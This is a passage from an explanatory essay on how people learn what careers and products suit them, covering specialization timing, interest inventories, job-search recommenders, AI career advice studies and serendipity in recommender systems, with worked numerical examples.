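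In Malamud's model, each course gives a student some skill in a field and a noisy signal of how well that field suits her. One simulation has two fields and 21 courses, and the table shows what that means for a student under each system.

| | Early choice | Late choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courses in each field before choosing | 2 | 6 |
| Courses in the chosen field by graduation | 19 | 15 |
| Courses in the other field | 2 | 6 |
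| Courses' worth of skill lost by switching fields | 17 | 9 |
| Uncertainty about fit when choosing (standard deviation, starting from 5) | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Students who choose a field early are more likely to pick the wrong one, but they also lose more by leaving it. If university mainly provides skills, late choosers should switch to unrelated work more often, because they lose less by switching. If what students learn about their fit matters enough, early choosers should switch more often, because more of them chose the wrong field.

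Malamud found that the English graduates switched more, even after accounting for field of study and region of work. Welsh students choose as early as English ones, and they switched at about the same rate. English and Scottish students with graduate degrees, who specialize at similar times, didn't differ either. These comparisons make a general difference between the countries a less likely explanation. They don't account for course length, however, because a Scottish honours degree usually takes four years and an English or Welsh one takes three. The extra year might help people choose work, whatever they studied in it.

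Students in England don't seem to have suffered much in the long run. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) used a survey of people who graduated in 1980. Those who went into work unrelated to their degree earned less at first, but their pay then grew faster, and most of the gap was no longer statistically significant after six years. Average pay and reported satisfaction didn't differ significantly between England and Scotland after adjusting for people's backgrounds and occupations. Many people who chose the wrong subject at seventeen therefore seem to have corrected the mistake by changing direction after university. However, the measures of satisfaction were crude, and six years is a long time to be on lower pay for someone with debts.

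### Moves that have nothing to do with fit

People also lose jobs that suit them. When a factory closes, everyone there changes jobs, but few learn anything about their tastes. Where work is scarce, people may stay for years in jobs they already know are wrong for them. The number of jobs someone has held is therefore a poor measure of how much they have learned about what they like. Topel and Ward (1986) attribute an important part of young men's rapid turnover to their weak attachment to the workforce. For example, a student who quits a warehouse job at the end of the summer adds to the count of short jobs without having decided whether the work suits her.

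Employers also learn how well a worker suits a job, and they may end it before she does. *Job matching and the distribution of producer surplus* reworks Jovanovic's model for workers who have no bargaining power. Their pay depends on what they could get elsewhere, not on how well they are doing, so they have no reason to quit a job they do badly, and the employer ends it instead. A worker's job history might look the same in both versions, but in this one it reflects what employers thought of her work, and she may have loved a job she lost.

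*Wage and Job Mobility of Young Workers* suggests that this learning happens mostly in the first two or three years. How well workers and firms matched was an important source of variation in young people's wages, but it could not explain why people left jobs after that. Later departures probably have more to do with better offers, layoffs or children.

### The cost of leaving

The table of teaching and planning doesn't include any loss from switching, but she might need another qualification, go months without pay and lose skills that only teachers use. Suppose she loses 3 points by switching. Starting with teaching is then worth 12.5 on average and starting with planning is worth 12, because planning is never bad enough to be worth leaving. If she would lose 4 points or more, both are worth 12, and she has no reason to start with the riskier job. The same is true of anyone who would lose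 too much by leaving.

If she teaches first, she also has an even chance of having to get through her first working years at 2 instead of at least 5. As with the cafés, someone with little to fall back on may be right to choose the safer option. Unemployment benefits could let more people take the riskier job, because they cover part of the cost when it goes wrong.

The risk of losing a job isn't equal for all workers either. Topel and Ward reported in 1986 that young Black men's jobs were significantly less stable than young white men's, and that jobs at large firms lasted longer than jobs at small ones. A worker whose jobs keep ending before he can judge them goes through the trouble of job shopping without learning much from it.

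The calculation also assumes that the planning office will still have an opening when she wants one. If employers hired fewer beginners, she would wait longer for a new job after leaving a bad one, which has the same effect as a higher switching cost. Young people would then change jobs less often, but that wouldn't show they were choosing better.

### How much a forecast could replace

An assistant can ask teachers about their pay and conditions on a user's behalf. Wages mattered so much in young men's moves that better information might have spared some of them one or two job changes.

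Fit is harder to forecast because it depends on the particular worker and the particular job. According to *Wage and Job Mobility of Young Workers*, differences in fit explained almost as much of the variation in new workers' wages as lasting differences between the workers did. An assistant that knew only a worker's general ability would miss these differences in fit, much as the speed-dating models failed to predict which particular people would like each other.

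A forecast also has to be quite accurate before it is worth following. In the two-stage example, she can expect 14 points if she starts with teaching and has no forecast. With an assistant that always predicted correctly whether teaching would be a 2 or a 10, she could expect 16. If the assistant is right three times out of four, starting with teaching is worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8 = 17 when it predicts a 10. When it predicts a 2, starting with teaching is worth 11, so planning is better at 12. On average she gets 14.5, a quarter of the gain from a perfect forecast. If the assistant wrongly predicts a 2 and she chooses planning, she never finds out that teaching would have been a 10. A forecast that was right two times out of three would not help her, because starting with teaching would be at least as good as planning whatever it predicted.

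These numbers depend on the first trial taking up half her working life. If she could find out from a single term in a classroom, she would lose much less by trying the job, and the forecast would have to be more accurate to be worth following. For a career such as surgery, which takes ten years of training before she does any of the real work, even a mediocre forecast could save her a great deal.

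Her first job should improve later forecasts. If what people learn about themselves carries over between occupations, as de Melo and Papageorgiou assume, a year of teaching would give the assistant evidence it could not have had when she was twenty-two, such as how she felt after a day of talking to people, or whether she minded having her work planned for her. But if that year has also changed what she wants, the answers she gave before it may be a poor guide, and the assistant should give more weight to what she did and enjoyed at work.

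## What interest tests and career algorithms can predict

If the young woman has never had a job, an assistant can ask about her interests instead of what she enjoyed at work. Psychologists have used questionnaires called interest inventories for this since the 1920s, and millions of Americans take one each year.

### From answers to a list

Many inventories use six types of interest that the psychologist John Holland proposed in 1959. Test-takers say how much they would like activities such as repairing an engine or teaching a child to read, and they get a score for each type. The table shows invented scores for the young woman and three occupations, on a scale from 1 to 7.

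| Type | What it involves | Her score out of 40 | Teacher | Town planner | Bookkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | Practical, physical and outdoor work | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Investigative | Analysis and science | 27 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Artistic | Creative work | 22 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Social | Helping and working with people | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Enterprising | Persuading and leading | 14 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
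| Conventional | Organizing and attention to detail | 15 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The simplest way to turn her scores into a list is to recommend occupations that match her highest score, Social. That list includes teaching but not planning. Another way is to rank occupations by how closely their six scores correlate with hers. Planning then comes first with a correlation of 0.66, ahead of teaching with 0.60 and bookkeeping with −0.43. So either career can come out ahead on the same answers, depending on the scoring rule.

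Her top type might also depend on which inventory she took. Phan, Chu and colleagues (2022) compared four major inventories in *What Do Interest Inventories Measure?* and found that they gave highly correlated scores but different top types. Her Social and Investigative scores are only three points apart, so she could easily be Investigative on another test.

The occupations' profiles come from analysing what each job involves. QIC-WD's guide *Career Interests* gives the example of a child welfare social worker, whom the American occupational database O*NET classes as Social first and Enterprising second. Other inventories, such as the Strong Interest Inventory, compare a person's answers with those of people already in each occupation. If accountants are more likely than other people to say they enjoy playing an instrument, that answer counts towards accountancy, although it has nothing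 to do with the work.

### Which jobs people end up in

A test's predictive validity, or how well its scores forecast a later outcome, depends on the outcome. Most research on interest inventories has looked at which job or subject people choose. *How Accurate Are Interest Inventories?* (Hanna, 2018) pooled 130 studies of 309,033 people and found that inventories matched their choices 50.3% of the time.

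In many of these studies, people took the test when they were already in the job or course, so the test didn't forecast anything. Hanna puts the hit rate at 54.6% for those studies and 40.3% for studies that tested people beforehand. Leaving out one very large study raises the second figure to 46.4%. This is odd because that study didn't test people beforehand, so the real figure for forecasts is uncertain.

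The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. It is 40.7% if a person has to score highest on the scale for her own occupation, and 71.1% if she only has to score higher on that scale than a comparison group does.

With six types, random guessing would be right 17% of the time. But types of job aren't equally common, so Hanna compares the hit rate for each type with its share of American employment in 2014.

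| Type of job | Workers whose scores matched their job | Share of US employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | 53.9% | 30.3% |
| Investigative | 57.2% | 5.5% |
| Artistic | 40.4% | 1.7% |
| Social | 52.6% | 17.9% |
| Enterprising | 45.1% | 21.9% |
| Conventional | 48.1% | 22.7% |

The inventories beat these chance levels for every type, but the comparison is rough because the people studied weren't typical workers. About 43% of those in the table had Investigative jobs, compared with 5.5% of the workforce.

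Another limitation of the table is that it shows how many people in Artistic jobs had matching scores, while someone taking a test would want to know how likely a person with her scores is to end up in such a job. Suppose 1,000 workers take a test, and 17 of them have Artistic jobs. At a hit rate of 40.4%, about 7 of the 17 would get an Artistic result. If 10% of the other 983 also got one, that would be about 98 more people. Only about one in fifteen people with an Artistic result would then have an Artistic job.

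### Doing the job well and liking it

Interests also predict how well people do their work. *Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) pooled 60 studies and found that interests were related to performance and persistence at work and in education. The match between a person's interests and her job or course predicted performance better than her interest scores alone. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017) reviewed 92 studies and found that performance correlated at 0.32 with this match and at 0.16 with interest scores alone.

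The link between matching interests and enjoying the job seems to be weaker. Kevin Hoff and his colleagues reviewed 105 studies with 39,602 participants and found that people whose interests matched their jobs were only slightly more satisfied, according to Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*. Earlier reviews disagreed about whether there was a link at all. *Interest Congruence and Job Satisfaction* (Earl, 2014) cites three that found none, while *How important is fitting in at work?* (80,000 Hours, 2013) cites one from 2005 that found a correlation of 0.16.

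If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.32 means about 60% of people with an above-average match perform better than average. With a correlation of 0.16, about 55% of people with an above-average match are more satisfied than average. With no correlation, both figures would be 50%.

Hoff points out that satisfaction also depends on the organization, the supervisor, colleagues and pay, which interest inventories don't measure. The weak link between interests and satisfaction may also partly reflect who takes which jobs. People who can't stand blood rarely become nurses, so studies of nurses include few people who are terribly matched to the job. An inventory might therefore be more useful for ruling out a job someone would hate than for choosing between two she would quite like. Hoff similarly says that people don't need a perfect fit as long as they don't hate the work.

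### Forecasts that people make come true

A test can predict someone's job without showing that the job suits them. In a town where most sons of miners become miners, a father's occupation would predict his son's well, even for sons who hated the mine. Discussing research that linked Twitter users' personalities to their jobs, the business psychologist Kiki Leutner told Nautilus that extroverts may be more common in certain jobs, but it's unclear whether they are better at them.

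When people take the test after starting work, the job may also have shaped their interests. Someone who has been an accountant for ten years may have come to like the work, or may say he does because he is used to thinking of himself as an accountant. His answers would then match his job even if he would have been just as happy working as a surveyor.

A test can also help bring about the outcome it forecasts. Suppose an inventory assigns each person one of the six types at random, and a sixth of people would end up in a job of their assigned type anyway. If one person in five follows the result and finds a job of that type, the hit rate will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6, or one third. That is twice the chance level, even though the test measures nothing about anyone's interests. Researchers could avoid this problem by withholding the results until people have chosen their jobs.

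People might follow a test result without noticing. A student with a Social result might read only about Social occupations, choose courses that lead to them, and mention the result to a teacher who then encourages her. If she never looks at anything else, this is identity foreclosure, though the test's publisher would count her as a success.

### Machine learning on the same answers

Newer methods can make more accurate predictions from the same questionnaires. *Investigating machine learning's capacity to enhance the prediction of career choices* (Song, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compared traditional profile matching with machine learning, using data from 81,267 people. Machine learning was more accurate overall, both for the jobs employed people held and for those unemployed people wanted. But it did especially well on common job categories and predicted rare ones too seldom.

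One would expect this from a program designed to be right as often as possible. Suppose the young woman's answers are five times as common among people in Artistic jobs as among people in Realistic ones. There are about 18 times as many Realistic jobs, so a Realistic job is still the better guess. If she would be happiest in a rare occupation, the more accurate program may be less likely to suggest it.

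An assistant could correct for this by ranking jobs according to how much more common her answers are among people who do them than among everyone else. Artistic jobs would then rank above Realistic ones. But the list would contain more jobs with few openings, and she might spend years failing to get one.

### Suggestions for people looking for work

Interest research mostly compares scores with what people chose. Randomized experiments with jobseekers can show whether suggestions change what people do.

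Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, invited 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, half of them could use a new version of the search page. When they entered an occupation, the page suggested other occupations that people often moved into from that one, or that needed similar skills. It could also show them where there was less competition for jobs.

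Job seekers who were given suggested occupations applied for a broader range of jobs and got 44% more interviews than those who weren't. People who had been searching narrowly gained the most, with about twice as many interviews as similar people without suggestions. Those who had already been searching broadly narrowed their search and showed no sign of getting more interviews. Belot and colleagues suggest that these people took an occupation's absence from the list as a sign that it suited them less.

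The study found no sign that more people got jobs, but it was too small to settle the question. A follow-up, *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022), tested similar suggestions with 800 people in England who had been out of work for more than five years on average. Those who got suggestions were 3 to 5 percentage points (20% to 40%) more likely than the other group to find a job that lasted six months and to reach an earnings threshold, but the results were significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers included about 600 people who never used the search page, the results fell just short of that level. The journal version (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) also reports larger effects for people who had been unemployed longer.

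*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on Sweden's biggest online job board, with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The system learned from users' clicks rather than from questions about their interests. If two people had clicked on many of the same advertisements, it showed each of them ones that only the other had clicked on.

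People who saw recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more and on other vacancies 1% less, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. The effects on applications were similar. Over the next six months, their employment was about 0.65% higher. If 600 of 1,000 jobseekers would have had work without the recommendations, about 604 would have it with them. The benefit for each person is tiny, but the system is cheap to run for a whole country.

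Le Barbanchon and colleagues also looked at why the effect on employment was so small. The extra applications would have raised employment in the recommended jobs by 3.1% if they had succeeded as often as other applications, but they succeeded less often, so the gain was about 2%. Extra competition for the recommended jobs made little difference. The effects were larger when the recommendations took people further from their usual occupation or area, and when fewer other people were looking at the vacancy. These figures are preliminary. The draft estimates that recommending a vacancy made someone 10% more likely to work at that workplace, while Le Barbanchon and colleagues give 5% in a talk abstract.

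Online job-search advice doesn't always help. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, a paper from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, reports on a French experiment with 212,277 people. A job-search website had no effect on how broadly they searched or whether they found work over 18 months. The researchers note that a nonprofit designed the French site, while researchers helped design the more successful ones and may have improved their content. Another difference, according to Belot and colleagues, is that the French advice didn't link directly to vacancies.

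All these experiments measured whether people got work, not whether they liked it. Keeping a job for six months is only weak evidence that someone likes it.

### Language models as career advisers

A chatbot can serve as both an interest inventory and a job board in one conversation, and it can take into account anything the user tells it. If she mentions her sex, that may affect the advice she gets.

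Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four leading models for advice on negotiating job offers for male and female candidates. The models recommended lower salary targets for the women. They put more emphasis on flexibility, well-being and caring for family for women, and on money, mobility and promotion for men. These differences closely followed the terms that human raters associated with caregivers and breadwinners.

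The study was about negotiating an offer, not choosing an occupation. But if men and women followed such advice and were content with what they got, the outcomes would look like evidence that they want different things. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), which examines gender and country bias in the occupations that models recommend, argues that people shouldn't use models for such recommendations at all, because the models are neither designed nor qualified to make them.

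*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking to an agent based on GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. The researchers ran it once with students and once with a broader online sample. People who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans than those who kept a journal.

Commitment may have fallen because the agent made people think of alternatives, which would help someone like Tom, who had never considered anything but dentistry. It may also have fallen because the agent made them doubt a sensible plan without giving them a better one. The fall doesn't show how many careers people were considering afterwards. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might have a different effect.

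Some of the benefit of an AI adviser may come from the questions it asks. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports an experiment with 517 people who used an AI career coach, filled in a written questionnaire on similar topics, or had no support. After two weeks, the coach group had made more progress towards their goals than the group without support, by a third of a standard deviation. They felt more accountable to someone than the questionnaire group did, but hadn't made significantly more progress.

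None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict which careers people would like. A model that knows only a user's age, education and interest scores may predict individual reactions no better than the digital twins did. It could still help by describing occupations the user has never heard of.

### Narrowing the list or choosing where to start

The same score can help or harm her, depending on how she uses it. Suppose she is considering three careers, one of which would be worth 9 points a year to her and the other two 5 each. A test ranks the best one first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. She will work for forty years, needs two years to learn what a career is worth to her, and loses nothing by switching.

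| What she does | Average total over forty years |
| --- | --- |
| Takes the career at the top of the list and never tries another | 280 |
| Tries the careers in a random order and stops at the 9 | 352 |
| Tries the careers in the test's order and stops at the 9 | 354.4 |

If she chooses her career by the test result alone, she does much worse than if she had never taken the test, because a wrong result loses her 4 points a year for the rest of her career. If she uses the result to decide what to try first, a wrong one loses her only 8 or 16 points in total. But the test then adds just 2.4 points, since she would soon have found the right career anyway. If each trial took ten years, as with surgery, following the test's order would give her an average of 332 points, compared with 320 for a random order.

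But she can't try several hundred occupations, so she has to rule most of them out. Dropping the worst matches for her interests is probably safer than keeping only the top five, because small differences near the top can depend on the scoring rule. She could also add occupations that interest her for reasons the test didn't cover. If switching occupations is expensive, as it often is, she has more reason to take a good forecast seriously and to look for cheaper trials, such as shadowing someone for a week.

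How an assistant presents the scores could affect which of these she does. The Career Development Institute cites research in which tests were better at guiding students towards careers of interest when the students could discuss the results with a counsellor. An assistant could show her that planning and teaching matched her about equally well, explain which of her answers favoured each, and suggest that she spend a day in both workplaces before accepting either offer. If it told her only that she was a Social type, she would have little to discuss.

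## Serendipity as a goal of recommender systems

A career test that compares the young woman's interests with job profiles will mostly suggest work that resembles what she already likes. Recommender systems for music, films and shopping can similarly get stuck offering people more of what they have already chosen. Many designers try to counter this by aiming for serendipity, which in this field means recommending items that are unexpected and welcome.

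### Five songs

The word "serendipity" originally described people who made discoveries "by accidents and sagacity" while looking for something else. *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from relevance, novelty and diversity. An item is relevant if it matches the user's interests, and novel if she doesn't already know it. It adds diversity if it differs from what she has chosen or seen before, though "diversity" can also mean how much the items in one list differ from each other. The table uses five songs that an app might play to the young woman to show how an item can meet some of these goals but not others.

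| Song | Relevant | Novel | Unlike what she usually plays | Unexpected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her favourite band's new single | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A Christmas hit she is sick of, in December | No | No | Yes | No |
| A folk song her grandmother used to sing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A death-metal track she hates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A guitar song from Mali that she loves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

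An app that aimed only for relevance could play her favourite band all day, and one that aimed only for novelty could play death metal. The song from Mali is serendipitous by any definition. The folk song is serendipitous if a song only has to be unexpected and welcome, but some researchers also require the song to be new to the listener.

### Scoring a surprise

One common way to score a list of N recommendations is

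S = (1/N) × Σᵢ Uᵢ × Vᵢ

Uᵢ is 1 if item i is unexpected, and Vᵢ is 1 if the user finds it useful; otherwise each is 0. Researchers count an item as unexpected if a very simple recommender, which needs only popularity counts or the user's history, would not have suggested it. To work out V, they need the user's rating or a substitute, such as whether she clicked.

Suppose the simple recommender suggests current hits and anything by artists she already plays. It would have suggested the new single and the Christmas hit, so only the other three songs are unexpected. She likes two of those, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. If the simple recommender suggested only hits, and her favourite band were obscure, the band's new single would also count as a pleasant surprise and the score would rise to 3/5 = 0.6. Other researchers avoid this dependence on the choice of simple recommender by treating everything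 she has rated, and anything similar, as expected.

Neither method measures what the user expects. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) points out that users know things the recommender has never observed. Someone who enjoyed the film *John Wick* will probably enjoy the sequel, but would probably have watched it anyway. The paper argues that a recommender should predict what a user would choose without help, then look for information that would lead her to something better.

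### Three ways to raise the score

The simplest way to make a list of recommended songs more serendipitous is to re-rank it. The system predicts how much a listener will enjoy each song and adds a bonus for how different it is from what they usually play. The designers choose how much weight to give the difference.

| Song | Predicted enjoyment | Difference | Total at weight 0 | Total at weight 0.5 | Total at weight 2 |
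| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New single | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Song from Mali | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| Death metal | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 21 |

A small bonus puts the song from Mali first, but a large one puts death metal first. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* found that people differ in how much novelty they can take, so a bonus that suits one listener may be too large for another.

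Another way is to include some items as trials and see how she responds. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that these items often don't interest the user. Bandit algorithms can choose trials more carefully, but *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that the ones it compares still learn from users' past moves between interests on the same platform. If the platform has rarely suggested Malian music to indie rock fans, its records contain few people who made that move, so the algorithm has little evidence for suggesting it.

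A language model can propose the move anyway, because it has read about both kinds of music elsewhere. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) tried this on a short-video platform with an early Gemini model. Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Bursting Filter Bubble*, describe a system for Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, that works in three steps:

1. A language model condenses a shopper's long history into a short profile.
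2. A smaller model reads the profile and proposes products that might pleasantly surprise her.
3. The app stores matching products for up to 24 hours and ranks them alongside its ordinary recommendations, with extra weight so that she sees enough of them.

To train the smaller model, the researchers had a larger model score its proposals from 1 to 6 and had human annotators decide the close cases. They considered it impractical to ask the shoppers themselves, so the smaller model learned from the larger model's and the annotators' estimates of what would surprise a shopper.

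### Podcasts on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) tested how personalization affects variety. Their experiment included 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed each of them ten "Podcasts to Try". A randomly chosen group got suggestions based mainly on the music they played, while the rest got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

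The researchers measured two kinds of variety. For each listener, they calculated

H = −Σ s × ln(s)

where s is the share of her listening in each category, such as comedy or news. If she plays only comedy, H is 0, and if she splits her time equally between comedy and news, it is 0.69. They also measured aggregate diversity, or how far listeners' mixes of categories were from the average mix. The two can move in opposite directions. Four people who all split their time between comedy and news have varied habits but identical ones. If they switch to comedy, news, sport and true crime respectively, each person's variety falls to zero while the variety across the group rises.

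Something like this happened on Spotify, though on a much smaller scale.

| Outcome | Change with personalized suggestions |
| --- | --- |
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Variety within each listener's podcasts | −11.5% |
| Variety across listeners | +6.0% |

The fall of 11.5% was measured only among people who played at least one podcast, and personalization changed who those people were, so it is not strictly an experimental result. Holtz and colleagues estimated a similar fall of 11.3% among people who would have played a podcast with or without personalization.

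This doesn't show that personalization got in the way of discovery. Personalization led 36% more people to try a podcast, and these newcomers accounted for the whole increase in streams. If people who played nothing count as having zero variety, average variety rose by 21%. The comparison was with a list of popular podcasts, so it also doesn't show what people would have found on their own.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared, which is the more worrying result for discovery. If the suggestions had helped many people develop a lasting taste for podcasts, more of the extra listening should have continued. However, the number of podcasts on the app's home page varied a lot over the following months, which may have affected what people played.

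Other experiments have found mixed effects on variety. Holtz and colleagues cite one on a news website in which each person's choices were also less varied. They cite another, by Lee and Hosanagar, that found the opposite pattern, in which each person's choices were as varied as before or more so, but overall variety fell. The effect probably depends on the algorithm, what people are choosing, and how researchers measure variety.

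### Listeners who branched out

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used the listening records of more than 100 million users to study how varied their listening was. The study counted listening as algorithmic if the songs came from personalized playlists, radio stations, charts or editors' playlists, and as user-driven if people had searched for the songs or played them from their own or other users' collections. Almost everyone's user-driven listening was more varied than their algorithmic listening. People whose listening grew more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had shifted away from algorithmic sources and towards their own collections.

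These findings are correlations, so recommendations may narrow people's listening, but people may also turn to them when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they feel curious. Variety also isn't the same as discovery, since someone could play the same twelve very different albums for years.

Varied listeners were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year than narrow listeners who played about as much. Among users of the free version, varied listeners were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. These differences give companies a reason to try increasing variety, but both might arise because people who love music tend to listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

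Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of the free version. When songs were chosen to match each user's taste instead of by popularity, users with narrow tastes played 26% more songs and users with broad tastes played 10% more. Matching therefore increases listening in the short term, but one week of play counts can't show whether anyone's taste developed.

### Do people enjoy being surprised?

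Chen and colleagues surveyed Taobao users in the winter of 2017–18. Each person saw one recommended product and rated it on nine statements, including whether it was unexpected or a pleasant surprise and whether they were satisfied with it. The analysis covered 2,348 people. Those who called the product a pleasant surprise tended to be more satisfied, even after accounting for how relevant, new and timely they found it.

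The paper describes this relationship as causal, but participants answered all the questions at once. Someone who liked the look of a kettle would probably agree that it was a pleasant surprise and that she was satisfied, even if the surprise hadn't made her more satisfied.

The survey also contained an experiment, in which one of four algorithms, chosen at random, picked the product. One algorithm picked the most popular product, and the others aimed for relevance, novelty or serendipity. People were most satisfied with the serendipity algorithm's picks. They found these no more unexpected than the relevance and novelty algorithms' picks, but more relevant and better timed, which may be why they liked them. They found the popular product the most unexpected and the least satisfying.

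The advantage over the relevance and novelty algorithms was clear only among people who scored high on a test of curiosity. Participants also judged the product from a picture and a short description, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would have enjoyed owning it.

Chen and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 475 users of a film recommender that bears more directly on discovery. Most kinds of serendipity were associated with people saying that a film had broadened their preferences, but none affected their satisfaction. A film can show someone that she likes slow Iranian dramas without being one of the better films she saw that month. In another study they cite, most of the 21 participants preferred a music recommender designed for serendipity, although participants rated its individual recommendations lower.

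Few researchers have studied serendipity from the user's side. Most work has relied on designers' assumptions about what creates it, according to *How Do Item Features and User Characteristics Affect Users' Perceptions*, which analyses survey answers from 467 film viewers and 11,383 Taobao shoppers.

### What newer systems have achieved

Google researchers made an influential case for exploration before language models began making recommendations. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues in its abstract that recommender systems have an inherent need for exploration, while many people saw it as something that makes recommendations worse for users in the short term and improves the system's data later. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) credits that paper with showing that exploration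 helps improve users' long-term experience. This improvement can be hard to detect. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement or a negative one, and looks for its benefits partly in the wider range of content that becomes available to everyone.

On Taobao, Xi and colleagues compared their language model with an earlier system that already aimed for serendipity. Over two weeks, the language model raised the share of unfamiliar items that shoppers saw from 18.3% to 24.0%. An item counted as unfamiliar if its category, brand or seller hadn't appeared on the shopper's screen in her last ten days of visits. Clicks on unfamiliar items rose by 29.6% and purchases of them by 27.6%, while total purchases fell by 0.7%.

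These gains are less impressive than they look. Going from 18.3% to 24.0% is a 31% increase, so if shoppers saw about as many items as before, they were no more likely to click on an unfamiliar one. The model seems to have found more surprises of about the same quality. That is still useful, because the extra items could easily have been worse.

Over four months, total purchases were 1% higher with serendipity features than in a small comparison group without them, and the number of people who scrolled past more than 200 items was 3% higher. Xi and colleagues treat this scrolling as a sign of a better experience, but it could also mean that some people took longer to find anything they wanted.

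Other recent tests also had larger effects on what people saw than on how much they used the service. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a test on the shopping app Dewu in which a language model suggested up to 16 possible new interests per user. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, but measures of use rose by 0.07% to 0.3%. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) describes a model that processed frames from short videos and increased novelty more than any other method it was compared with.

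In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model described the established interests of a video platform's users and new ones they might like. Videos chosen for the new interests appeared 41% less often, apparently because the platform's ranking models ranked familiar content higher. But users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. This suggests that the platform was hiding videos people would have enjoyed. The higher viewing rate may also be partly a selection effect, because if the ranking models showed only the most promising unfamiliar videos, users might have been much less likely to watch the rest.

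### Planned surprises

It seems possible for a company to engineer serendipity, despite the objection that a planned surprise isn't an accident. INSEAD Knowledge's *In Support of Serendipity* contrasts algorithms with a bookshop, where a reader might pick up a book from the central display that is unrelated to what she has read before. Somebody chose the books on that display too, presumably to sell them. The reader still finds something she wasn't looking for, and it is hard to see why the shop's intention should matter to her.

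The bookshop's table is the same for everyone who walks in, but a recommender picks the surprise for her in particular, so it has more control over how her tastes develop. It also takes over some of the "sagacity". In the shop, she has to notice that an odd-looking book might suit her, but the app has already predicted this. INSEAD Knowledge suggests letting users decide how much unrelated content they get, which would return some of that control.

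A more cynical view is that serendipity is a way to keep customers. Xi and colleagues say they aim to keep users "engaged and intrigued" without losing clicks or revenue. The surprises can still be worthwhile, since a listener who finds music she loves has a good reason to stay. But helping people discover what they like can conflict with keeping them on the app. If the song from Mali inspires the young woman to take up the guitar and spend her evenings practising, she has discovered something important about herself, but the app's figures will show that she is using it less.

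The best evidence that recommendations can help people learn their tastes comes from an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 films the site rated most highly for each of more than 1,000 users and divided them at random into three groups. Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films the researchers left alone, 1.4% of those the researchers asked them about but didn't recommend, and 3.0% of those the site recommended. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction.

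Watching a film seemed to change what people expected of similar films, but the researchers found no such effect from a recommendation alone. So a recommendation can get someone to try a film, but she seems to learn what else she might like only by watching it. This is a reason for an assistant to play her a song from Mali rather than add "likes Malian guitar" to her profile and tell her so.

A system that recommends a welcome surprise is still predicting that she will like something, even if she wouldn't have expected to, and it scores only when the prediction is right. The death-metal track scores zero, even if hearing it taught her something about her taste. A system that maximizes serendipity will therefore avoid some recommendations that would be worth trying.

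Suppose one unfamiliar dish has a 60% chance of being as good as her usual 7, another has a 10% chance of being a 10, and she would otherwise dislike them. The first has an expected serendipity score of 0.6 and the second 0.1, so the system would order the first. But that dish can't improve on what she already eats. The second would add an expected 0.3 points to every later dinner, so it is a much better choice if she has years of dinners ahead of her.

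## Who pays when a recommender explores for everyone

A recommender that serves many people can use one person's dinner to find out what the others would like. Suppose 100 people with the same tastes each plan one dinner out. They all know a café worth 6 points. The new café across the road, as before, has a 30% chance of being an 8 and a 70% chance of being a 4. That averages 5.2, so nobody tries it, and the group gets a total of 600 points.

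If one of them tried it and told the rest, she would expect to lose 0.8 points. Each of the other 99 would have a 30% chance of gaining 2 points, so together they would expect to gain 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 points. When a single person faced this choice, she made up the loss on her own later visits, but here the person who tries it takes the whole loss and the others get all the benefit.

### Giving advice without giving the reason

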